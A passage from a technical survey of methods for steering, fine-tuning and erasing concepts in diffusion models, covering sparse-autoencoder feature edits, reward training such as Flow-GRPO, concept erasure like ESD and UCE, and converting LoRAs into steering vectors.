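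On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron averaged 97.9% for style erasure across unlearning accuracy and the two retain accuracies. The best competing method, ESD, which fine-tunes the weights, averaged 91.2%. For objects, SAeUron averaged 83.7%, behind SalUn, another method that changes the weights, at 94.3%. A single dictionary can also erase several styles at once. When Cywiński and Deja erased six styles in sequence, the other methods increasingly damaged the remaining concepts, while SAeUron largely preserved them.

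Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, place the SAE in the text encoder instead. Their dictionary for removing unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 3,072 features, of which 32 can be active at a time. The user describes a concept in words, and the SAE encodes this description $x_C$. The host then adds the decoded result to the embedding $x$ of the actual prompt:

$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big).$$

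A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. For I2P prompts, a detector found nudity in 17.8% of images without steering and in 0.36% when steering used a description of nudity and $\lambda=-0.5$. The table also gives the average over four sets of adversarial prompts, which people or programs designed to get around safety measures. For these prompts, Kim and Ghadiyaram used $\lambda=-0.7$.

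| Method | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, adversarial prompts | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 87.1% | 31.3 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| TraSCE, which steers the run with gradients | 0.45% | 5.8% | 29.9 |
| MACE, which changes the weights | 1.51% | 1.7% | 28.7 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 30.8 |

Of these methods, Concept Steerers lowered the CLIP score least. It added 0.14 seconds to a generation time of 3.02 seconds, while TraSCE added more than 12 seconds. In a study, 22 people compared pairs of harmless images and chose the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

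These are good results for a method that takes little compute, though the SAE was trained on the same I2P prompts used for the test in the first column. They also provide little evidence about single features, because the method subtracts the entire sparse code of a description. This makes it work much like a steering vector reconstructed from the SAE's features. The comparison doesn't include subtracting the description's embedding without an SAE, which would show how much the sparse features contribute.

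### What suppression does to the activations

Suppression in SAeUron may go wrong because its formula can give features large negative values. Suppose a feature has a value of 3, its average on cat images is 2, and $\gamma=-10$. The new value is −60. Active features are normally positive, so the decoder wasn't trained on such values. If the feature's direction has length 1, the edit moves the activation by 63 units, while the original activations are only about 100 units long.

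Cassano and colleagues measured how far such edits push activations outside their usual range. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE on UnlearnCanvas's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an existing SAE on SDXL-Turbo. At the middle of each method's range of strengths, the share of activation values outside the original distribution was 28% for SAeUron, 28% for SAEmnesia, 19% for G-SAE and 84% for the SDXL-Turbo SAE. Weaker edits caused less damage but often left the object in the picture.

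Suppression also damaged the images. A vision-language model found artefacts in 43–61% of images after suppression, compared with 1–2% of ordinary images. These included grey patches, almost uniform images and faint silhouettes. In a check on 150 images, people found artefacts in 91% of the SAEmnesia images, while the model found them in 40%, so the automatic count may seriously understate the problem.

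UnlearnCanvas scores don't reveal this damage directly, so the high scores for feature suppression are weaker evidence of control than they appear.

### Replacing the affected patches

The features can still be useful for locating the object. Cassano and colleagues mark a patch if any of the concept's features is more active there than on average, then overwrite the marked patches with unmarked ones from the same image. Let $M_p$ be 1 for a marked patch and 0 otherwise. The activation at position $p$ becomes

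$$\tilde X_p=(1-M_p)\,X_p+M_p\,X_q,$$

where $q$ is an unmarked position that the method draws at random, separately for each marked patch. If a horse covers 40 of 256 patches, the method copies activations from the other 216 into those 40. It repeats this at each denoising step. Every copied vector comes from the network's own computation, so its values are normal, though it may be unusual in its new surroundings. The method has no strength to tune, whereas the suppression methods had to try six to nine strengths for each concept.

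The next table shows each pipeline with suppression and then with patch replacement. The average covers the three UnlearnCanvas accuracies. For SDXL-Turbo it covers only two, because the researchers could not measure style retention fairly on a model that had not been fine-tuned for the benchmark.

| Pipeline | Objects erased | Average | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% → 85.4% | 82.29% → 84.35% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
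| SAEmnesia | 94.7% → 91.4% | 91.51% → 93.45% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% → 94.0% | 89.94% → 95.33% | 43.1% → 22.5% |
| SAE on SDXL-Turbo | 13.9% → 14.4% | 49.74% → 50.24% | 61.0% → 8.0% |

The best average, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, previously the best SAE-based method for objects. It is only about one point above SalUn, a difference similar to the reported uncertainty. The reduction in artefacts is much clearer. When 26 people compared SAEmnesia's images using replacement and suppression, they preferred replacement in 75% of judgements and suppression in 4%. In most of the rest, they called both images bad.

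Replacement also helped SAEmnesia reduce nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across 4,703 images, the unmodified model produced 743 exposed body parts, suppression left 47 and replacement left 27. Artefacts appeared in 98% of the images made with suppression and 40% of those made with replacement. With SAeUron, replacement did slightly worse than suppression, leaving 21 exposed body parts instead of 18.

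The marked region has to be large enough for replacement to erase the object reliably. Replacing only the patches marked by SAeUron's features erased objects in 49% of images. Adding a margin of one patch on every side raised this to 85%, but lowered the share of correctly preserved styles from 98% to 87%. Such a margin expands a 6 × 6 region from 36 patches to 64. Using the nearest unmarked patch as the replacement worked less well than using a random one, perhaps because nearby patches still contain traces of the object.

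On SDXL-Turbo, replacement produced cleaner pictures but erased the object in only 14% of them. Adversarial prompts can also make replacement fail, and with SAeUron's features they weakened it more than they weakened suppression.

Replacement can also make fewer kinds of change. It can remove something that occupies part of an image, but if the concept covers every patch, the method has nothing to copy and uses random noise instead. A style would often cover the whole image, and Cassano and colleagues tested only objects and nudity. Replacement can't make a horse slightly larger or add one to an empty field, whereas raising a feature can sometimes add a concept. Tinaz and colleagues added objects and styles this way when they intervened at the right stage of denoising.

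### Better detection without better steering

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tested detection and steering separately for several dictionary designs. Their new design follows activations over six points in a run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of an activation carries over from one point to the next, and a linear formula predicts about 67% of the variation at the later points. The method subtracts this prediction:

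$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at point $i$. The SAE then learns from the first activation and the unpredicted changes $r_i$. Each feature can therefore describe something that enters at one point and continues afterwards.

For the detection test, the researchers changed the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They then used a simple classifier to identify that step from the change in the features. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

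For the steering test, they took the difference between the features of two images, converted it into a change in the activations, and added this change to the region they wanted to edit. They compared the methods at the same average change in the image, measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look. The table shows the gain in CLIP similarity to the target prompt.

| What the method learns from | Correct switch time | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
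|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted changes over the whole run | 45% | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Unpredicted changes, one dictionary per point | 63% | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Raw activations over the whole run | 31% | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| Raw activations, one dictionary shared across points | 35% | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| Raw activations, without a dictionary | 51% | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The designs differ clearly in detection. In steering, the 95% intervals extend about 0.10 to 0.17 on either side of each value, and most differences could be due to chance. The exception is the first design's lead over the shared dictionary at the larger image change. Steering with a plain difference in activations did about as well as steering with most dictionaries.

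The experiment used complete sets of feature differences, so it doesn't show whether any single named feature is a good control. It does show that a dictionary can make it easier to identify when a change happened without making the change easier to produce. Five features from the new design identified the switch time in 40% of cases, but they identified the kind of edit no better than chance.

### Diffusion transformers and text models

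Yeung and colleagues repeated the detection test on the transformer DiT-XL/2. They switched the class label at one of three steps, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Five features from their design identified the correct step 62% of the time, compared with 54% for a dictionary shared across steps. But the overall size of the feature change alone identified the step 85–90% of the time, so naming the features was of limited use. This experiment didn't test steering. Kim and Ghadiyaram steered FLUX.1-dev, also a transformer, but showed only example images.

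There is more evidence on steering for text. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) trained SAEs on the diffusion language models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, added feature directions at each of 30 denoising steps, and compared the results with feature steering in ordinary language models of similar size. At layer 27, the best Dream SAE raised the score for the intended concept by 0.33 and lowered perplexity by 18%, while steering Qwen2.5-7B raised the concept score by 0.03 and perplexity by 19%. At layer 14, Qwen had the better combined score.

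These results suggest that SAE features can be useful controls in text diffusion, especially in late layers. Both kinds of model were steered with the same range of strengths, but a diffusion edit acts repeatedly on the same text, so it may have a larger total effect than an edit that acts once as each word appears. The comparison also didn't include steering vectors made without an SAE, so it's unclear whether the SAE's features or the repeated editing helped.

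Wang and colleagues tested the features' meanings separately. One language model described what activated a feature, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Predictions based on a description can be accurate even if adding the feature produces poor text.

### Testing the detector and the control

A test of detection should use new images with and without the concept, and count the patches that the features miss or wrongly mark. Control should be tested separately on generated images, with a steering vector made without an SAE for comparison, to show whether the SAE improves on a simpler edit.

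Comparing suppression with replacement can help to show whether artefacts come from poor detection or from the edit itself. In Cassano and colleagues' tests with SAeUron, suppressing the features for birds left artefacts in 98% of images. Using the same features to choose patches for replacement reduced this to 4%, so the features could locate the birds and the suppression was at fault. For dogs, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researchers attribute such differences between objects to how well the SAE detects them, so the first thing to try for dogs is a better detector.

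An operator can also use the SAE's edits as training targets, which removes the need to run the SAE at every step. Xiahou and colleagues suppress the chosen features once, record the edited block's output, and train the block's weights to reproduce it. On SDXL-Turbo, running SAeUron adds 73% to the generation time (Cywiński and Deja report 10% for their own setup), while the retrained block adds nothing. But the training targets come from the same kind of negative scaling, so they can contain its distortions too.

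## Changing the weights

Xiahou and colleagues trained a block to reproduce an edit they had made to its activations. More often, people who change a model's weights start with pictures of what they want, a score they can compute for any output, or only the name of something the model should stop generating. The training method depends largely on which of these they have.

### Training on pictures

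DreamBooth, which Ruiz and colleagues published in 2023, teaches a model one particular subject, such as the user's dog. The user supplies three to five photos and captions each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it learns to denoise these photos when given that caption. Because DreamBooth changes the weights, it usually reproduces a dog's markings more accurately than textual inversion, which learns only a vector for a new word and leaves the network unchanged.

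With so few photos, the model easily overfits. The dog appears in the same pose or on the same sofa whatever the prompt asks for, and prompts for "a dog" start to produce the user's dog. To prevent the second problem, DreamBooth adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_t,\text{"a [V] dog"})\|^2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon'-\hat\epsilon(x'_t,\text{"a dog"})\|^2,$$

where $x'$ are pictures of dogs that the original model generated before training. The first term teaches the new subject, and the second preserves the old meaning of "a dog". To detect overfitting, one can save the model at several points in training and ask each version for the subject in new settings and for other dogs.

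Training fewer weights can also help. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) applied DreamBooth to PixArt-α but trained only the 9 of its 28 blocks that contributed most to drawing the subject's class. The resulting model followed prompts such as "a [V] dog in origami style" better than a model with all blocks trained, and it altered the usual appearance of huskies and golden retrievers less.

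LoRA can use the same pictures and loss, but it trains only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves as before when training begins. To teach a style, people often use a few dozen captioned pictures with varied subjects, because anything the pictures have in common can become part of the style.

Neither method gives precise control over layout, such as where a dancer's elbow should be. ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, accepts a map of edges, depth or body pose along with the prompt. It freezes the original U-Net, copies the half that shrinks the image, and trains the copy to read the map. For one block $F$ with input $x$ and map $m$, the output becomes

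$$F(x;\theta)+Z_2\big(F(x+Z_1(m);\theta_{\text{copy}})\big),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small layers whose weights start at zero. The new branch therefore adds nothing at first and can't disrupt the model with random values. It can still learn, because the gradient for the weights in $Z_2$ depends on their input, which isn't zero.

Training a ControlNet usually requires tens of thousands to millions of captioned pictures with matching maps. An edge detector, depth estimator or pose detector can produce the maps automatically from ordinary pictures. Each kind of map normally needs its own branch, which adds computation at every denoising step. Removing the branch restores the original model exactly.

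### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A reward scores the images a model produces but gives no example of a correct one, so the training algorithm has to determine which denoising steps deserve credit for the score. DDPO, by Black and colleagues (2023), treats each step as a decision in which the model produces the next state from the prompt, the noise level and the current state. The reward is given only after the last step.

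Suppose a noisy sampler draws the next state $x_s$ from a normal distribution around the mean that the network predicts. Policy-gradient training changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{steps}} A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_s\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the finished image did than expected. If the network predicts a mean of 0.30 for some value and the sampler happens to draw 0.36, a good final image moves the prediction towards 0.36 and a bad one moves it away. Every step in a run gets the same credit, including steps that made no difference, so the method needs many images to average out the errors. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so an object counter can supply the reward.

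Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted this method to models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which normally use a deterministic sampler. With such a sampler there are no alternative decisions to compare, so they replaced it during training with a noisy one that gives the same distribution at every noise level. For each prompt they generate 24 images and compute

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

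In a group of four images with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct image gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all the images fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When 1% of images succeed and the reward is either 0 or 1, this happens in 79% of groups of 24. Partial credit reduces the problem. For counting, Liu and colleagues give a reward of 0.75 when the prompt asks for four objects and the image shows five.

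Two restraints keep the training stable. The first limits how much one batch of images can change the probability of any decision. The second is a KL penalty for leaving the original model, which at each step works out to a constant times

$$\|v_\theta(x_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original networks predict. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a loss with both restraints.

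Liu and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 A800 processors. They used 10 denoising steps during training and 40 afterwards. The 10-step images had visible artefacts, but their relative scores were still informative, and training ran more than four times as fast. The next table compares training with and without the KL penalty. The researchers computed DeQA, which measures visible distortions, and ImageReward on a separate, varied set of prompts.

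| Reward | KL penalty | Accuracy on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 63% on GenEval, 59% on text | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct text | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval model earned a higher reward by producing worse-looking pictures, because the reward does not measure how good a picture looks. The penalty prevented most of this damage with almost no loss of accuracy, though training took longer.

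The gains went beyond the training prompts. With the penalty, accuracy on GenEval prompts about positions rose from 24% to 99%. On objects absent from the training prompts, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. The model had trained on two to four objects, but its accuracy for five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. On another benchmark, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

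With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty instead made different seeds produce nearly identical pictures in a single style. The model trained without the penalty had a higher aesthetic score than the penalised one (6.15 compared with 5.92) and a slightly higher PickScore, so neither score would have revealed the loss of variety.

### Preference pairs and reward gradients

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, of which people preferred one. It needs no separate reward model. Let $e^w$ and $e^l$ be the network's squared denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images. The loss is

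$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\big[(e^w_{\text{ref}}-e^w_\theta)-(e^l_{\text{ref}}-e^l_\theta)\big]\Big),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and "ref" marks the original model. Training lowers the loss by improving on the preferred image more than on the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the original.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both images. Suppose both errors start at 0.10. Lowering the preferred image's error to 0.08 while the rejected one's stays at 0.10 makes the difference 0.02. Raising the preferred image's error to 0.12 and the rejected one's to 0.14 gives the same difference. It helps to track the error on preferred images as well as the loss.

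Liu and colleagues compared this approach with Flow-GRPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group for preference training. Pairs generated by the model being trained worked better than pairs from the original model, because they show the mistakes it currently makes. Flow-GRPO did better than training on either kind of pair. Preference training also sometimes collapsed when $\beta$ was very small.

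If the reward is differentiable, one can also send its gradient back through the denoising run to the weights, as DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues (2023), does:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,r(F_\theta(z)),$$

where $F_\theta(z)$ is the image that the model produces from noise $z$. Each image then tells training how to change every weight, whereas a policy gradient has to infer this from many random attempts. But, as in noise optimisation, sending the gradient back through every step takes a lot of memory. DRaFT can reduce this by using only the last few steps, which gives less information about layout, since the earlier steps settle it. The direct gradient also makes it easy to find patterns that the reward model overrates. If the reward keeps rising while all the pictures take on the same colours or texture, training has gone too far.

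### Removing a concept

ESD, published by Gandikota and colleagues in 2023, needs only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains the other copy to match the target

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\hat\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}-\eta\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

ESD's training target reverses classifier-free guidance. If the frozen model predicts 0.2 for some value without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", the target at $\eta=1$ is −0.1. When a user later prompts for Van Gogh with a guidance weight of 5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −1.3 instead of 1.7, if the unprompted prediction hasn't changed. Guidance therefore pushes the image away from the style. ESD trains only the cross-attention layers to erase styles that users request by name, and the other layers to erase nudity, which can appear without being named.

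UCE, also by Gandikota and colleagues, changes the cross-attention weights in a single calculation. These weights turn each text vector $c$ into a key $W_Kc$ and a value $W_Vc$. The user chooses a replacement $c^*$ for each concept in a set $E$, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", and lists concepts $P$ to preserve. For each matrix, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-W_{\text{old}}c^*\|^2+\sum_{c\in P}\|Wc-W_{\text{old}}c\|^2,$$

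and the solution is

$$W=W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c^*c^\top+\sum_{P}cc^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}cc^\top+\sum_{P}cc^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The edited model responds to "Van Gogh" much as the original responded to "painting". The calculation relies on fixed text vectors, so it doesn't apply directly to joint-attention models such as FLUX.1.

A simple case shows why such edits damage nearby concepts. If one replaces a single concept $c$ and otherwise changes the matrix as little as possible, the output for another concept $c'$ changes by

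$$W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,\frac{c\cdot c'}{c\cdot c}.$$

If the vectors for two painters have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the second painter receives 60% of the change meant for the first. The preservation list counteracts this, though most directly for the concepts on it.

Nguyen, Phan and Doan tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024). They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used a classifier to check whether pictures still showed the requested object. In a separate test, they erased nudity and counted exposed body parts in images generated from about 4,700 I2P prompts.

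| Method | Erased object still recognised | Other objects recognised | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% | 798 |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% | 88 |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% | 229 |

ESD erased objects more completely than UCE but did far more damage to the others. After it erased chain saws, the classifier recognised the other nine objects in only 29% of images. UCE preserved the other objects, but the classifier still recognised churches in 15% of images and garbage trucks in 16% after UCE had erased them. UCE's weaker result on nudity is consistent with its method, since an edit tied to particular words can miss prompts that imply nudity without naming it.

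The same trade-off appeared when Nguyen and colleagues erased one of five painters' styles. ESD changed pictures in the erased style by an average of 0.40 on a scale of perceptual difference, and pictures in the other styles by 0.30. UCE changed them by 0.20 and 0.07. Separate tests are needed to determine whether either kind of erasure survives deliberate attempts to undo it.

### Where a concept sits in the weights

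If a concept depended on only a few weights, one could edit those and leave the rest alone. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for such places in Stable Diffusion with causal tracing:

1. Run the normal prompt and save the activations.
2. Add random noise to the word vectors for the concept, such as "Van Gogh", so that the style disappears from the picture.
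3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but copy one layer's saved activations back in.
4. If the style returns, that layer's activations carry enough information to restore it.

In the U-Net, many layers could restore a concept, and the layers that restored styles differed from those that restored objects. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore a concept, at the last word of the concept's name. A closed-form edit of that layer removed or updated a concept in under a second.

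Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such layer in the text encoders of two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. In another test, they gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept and gave all other layers the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, 3 of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and 5 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. Those for the identity of the British monarch were around layer 6, and those for the US president were around layer 12.

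Transformers also differ in how widely concepts are spread across their blocks. Zarei and colleagues measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image through each block's attention, then checked the ranking by giving the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In PixArt-α, 4 of the 28 blocks were enough to locate the styles of about 80% of artists, but Van Gogh's style required about 12.

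These tests find where information about a concept enters or passes through the network, which may not be where the weights store it. Nguyen and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who found that editing layers that causal tracing had not selected also changed stored facts in language models. The location can still be useful for training. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles by training only 5 blocks of PixArt-α. This worked about as well as training all 28, preserved other styles better, and used 15–20% less training time and about 30% less memory.

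Component attribution examines the weights directly. Nguyen and colleagues define a number $J$ that is large when the concept's name strongly changes the network's prediction, and estimate how much each weight $w_i$ contributes to it:

$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

Each weight's score is its value multiplied by its gradient, so a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 has a score of 0.1. One backward pass gives the scores for all the weights, without removing them one by one. Setting about 0.1% of the weights to zero reduced recognition of the erased object from 78% to 1.8%, while recognition of other objects fell to 71%. A similar edit for nudity left 43 exposed body parts, fewer than ESD or UCE left.

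Weights with negative scores suppress the concept. Removing these weights raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7% to 28% and of chain saws from 69% to 98%. Removing them also increased nudity on I2P prompts, so the same method can make a model less safe.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights. But they also tested the edited model with two published attacks, which use its internals to search for prompts that make it generate nudity again. These attacks succeeded 68–69% of the time. The deleted weights were important for ordinary prompts, but the model could evidently still generate nudity using the remaining ones.

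The dispute is clearest for memorised images, which a model reproduces almost exactly from its training data. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traces them to individual neurons that can be deleted without retraining. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) finds that different sets of memorised prompts identify very similar sets of neurons, and that deleting these neurons works on Stable Diffusion 2.0 as well as 1.5.

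Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, tested whether deletion removes memorised images or only breaks their link to the original captions. Given those captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of the memorised images. It reproduced 20% after deletion with NeMo and none after deletion with a pruning rule called Wanda. The researchers then searched for other text embeddings that would produce the same images, and with these the model reproduced 99% after NeMo and 72% after Wanda. The same search almost never reproduced training images that the model hadn't memorised, so it was not simply encoding the images in the embeddings.

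The successful embeddings were scattered widely. Embeddings that produced the same image caused activations that differed about as much as those caused by the captions of unrelated memorised images, and the pruning methods selected different weights for different embeddings. Deleting ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the images but substantially damaged the model.

Training all the weights worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the model to produce similar but not identical pictures from such embeddings, mixing in ordinary training data. After five passes through the data, it reproduced only 2% of the memorised images, and its FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Training a LoRA for the same purpose failed. Changing a few weights can therefore block the usual path from a caption to an image, but removing the image itself seems to require changing more of them. Nearly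 all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because no comparable set of memorised prompts is public for newer models.

### A small controller beside a frozen model

Most of these training methods aim to change the output while staying close to the original model. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, build a framework on this idea. They start with the pretrained sampler's probabilities for the next state, $p_0(x_s\mid x_t,c)$, and let a controller reweight them:

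$$p_u(x_s\mid x_t,c)=p_0(x_s\mid x_t,c)\,\exp\big(u(x_s,x_t,c)\big),$$

with $u$ chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The best controller maximises the final reward minus $\tau$ times the total KL divergence from the pretrained sampler. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and their expected results, after later penalties, are worth 1 and 0. At $\tau=0.5$, the controller weights them by $e^{2}$ and $e^{0}$, so it chooses the better one 88% of the time. Over a whole run, these choices produce the tilted distribution with $\lambda=1/\tau$.

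Several existing methods follow from the same objective. When $\tau=0$, the objective's policy gradient is the same as DDPO's, and with a KL penalty it resembles DPOK's. One can also train the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, weighting each image by $\exp(r/\tau)$.

The framework also suggests what to train. Since the best sampler is a reweighted version of the old one, its prediction can be the frozen prediction plus a correction:

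$$\hat\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_0+k\,s_\theta(\mu_0,c,t).$$

The small network $s_\theta$ receives the prompt, the noise level and $\mu_0$, the frozen model's predicted mean for the next state. It doesn't need the frozen model's weights or activations, so a company could keep those private and still let customers train controllers, provided that it shares $\mu_0$ at every step. Users can change the strength $k$ after training.

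Yang and colleagues tested the controller on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often the changed model's image scored higher than the original's on HPS, a learned preference score.

| Part trained | Size in millions of weights | Trained on preferred pictures | Trained on reward-weighted pictures | Trained by policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 12 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
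| Side network without the framework's formula | 12 | 56.6% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| LoRA | 17 | 57.7% | 61.1% | 90.5% |
| LoRA and controller together | 16 | 69.6% | 65.6% | 93.5% |
| LoRA and controller separately, then combined | 16 | 69.6% | 70.9% | 93.2% |

The formula helps, since a side network of the same size did much worse without it. But the controller beat LoRA only with the two weaker forms of training. With policy gradients, LoRA did much better, which suggests that access to the model's internals matters most when training optimises the reward aggressively. HPS was also the reward in two of the three columns. The researchers reported the best of several values of $k$ for the controller, which favours it somewhat.

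### Combining adapters

Users often attach several LoRAs at once, for example one for a character and one for a style. Each layer then computes with

$$W+s_1B_1A_1+s_2B_2A_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths. Neither adapter learned to allow for the other. If both training sets consisted of softly lit photos, each adapter may add 3 units of soft lighting to some activation, and together they add 6. The pictures can look washed out even though each adapter works well alone. In other cases one adapter dominates, or two characters exchange features.

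Separately trained parts don't always conflict. In Yang and colleagues' tests, combining a LoRA and a controller after training worked about as well as training them together, and better with reward-weighted pictures. But both parts were trained for the same goal, so the result is only weak evidence that parts trained separately for a character and an unrelated style would combine well.

One can find a conflict by generating images from the same prompts and seeds with each adapter alone and with both, at several strengths. Lowering both strengths reduces an overshoot but also makes the character less recognisable. If no setting preserves both the character and the style, the remaining option is to train one adapter on pictures of the character in the desired style, provided such pictures exist.

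## Reaching the same goal with weights or with activations

A LoRA affects an image only through the activations that the changed weights produce. In principle, one could change those activations directly instead. Whether this works as well depends on how much the effect of the weight change varies between inputs.

### When a weight change acts like a constant

If a layer turns an input $z$ into $Wz+b$, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W z$ to the output, which depends on the input. A steering vector adds the same vector whatever the input is. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes LoRA as a change to $W$ and steering as a change to only the bias $b$.

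A rank-one LoRA, $\Delta W=ua^\top$, adds $(a\cdot z)\,u$ to the layer's output for input $z$. The direction is always $u$, but the amount depends on the input. If $a\cdot z$ is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for three inputs, adding the fixed vector $2u$ has almost the same effect as the LoRA. If it is 0, 2 and 4, the average addition is still $2u$, but the fixed vector changes the output for the first input, which the LoRA would not change, and makes only half of the LoRA's change for the third.

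*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified attention layer, that rank-one updates to the value or output matrices move activations along a single direction. Updates to the query or key matrices change which tokens the layer attends to, so the resulting shift can vary in direction between inputs, which makes a fixed vector a poor substitute for these updates.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give a recipe for converting a LoRA into a steering vector. Let $h(x,s)$ be an activation for input $x$ when the LoRA has strength $s$. For small $s$,

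$$h(x,s)\approx h(x,0)+s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0).$$

The steering vector is the average of this derivative over many inputs. To combine several LoRAs, one adds their vectors. The conversion has two sources of error. First, the activation may not change along a straight line as $s$ grows, and Kunda and colleagues' bound on this error grows at least with the square of the strength. Second, the derivative may vary between inputs, which the average ignores. In tests on language models, the converted vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods did.

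Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, used a similar approximation to find the best place to steer. Changing the input to a block's feed-forward network can't reproduce updates to that network's last matrix, so steering after the network is better. But in the Llama model they measured, the feed-forward network accounted for only 40–70% of the size of the block's output, so they steered the output of the whole block, which also includes what attention and the skip connection contribute. Konovalova and colleagues found the same place best in FLUX.1-schnell.

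On language tasks, this kind of steering came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. However, the method computes each shift from the current activation, so the result doesn't show that a constant shift would be enough.

### Fitting constants to reward-trained models

Meral and colleagues tested constants in diffusion transformers. They took eight public image and video models that others had trained with policy gradients, such as Flow-GRPO, and tried to reproduce each one's improvement by adding vectors to the block outputs of the original, frozen model:

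$$\tilde h_{\ell,i}=h_{\ell,i}+\alpha\,s_{\ell,p,k}\qquad\text{for every token } i.$$

The vector depends on the block $\ell$, the pass $p$ (with or without the prompt) and the half of the run $k$ (first or second). Where a model processes image and text tokens separately, each type of token has its own vectors. The vectors are the same for every prompt, seed and position. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA from reward training.

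To fit the vectors, the researchers generate images with the reward-trained model and add noise to them. They then adjust only the vectors, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E\,\big\|v_s(x_t,t,y)-v_{\text{RL}}(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2,$$

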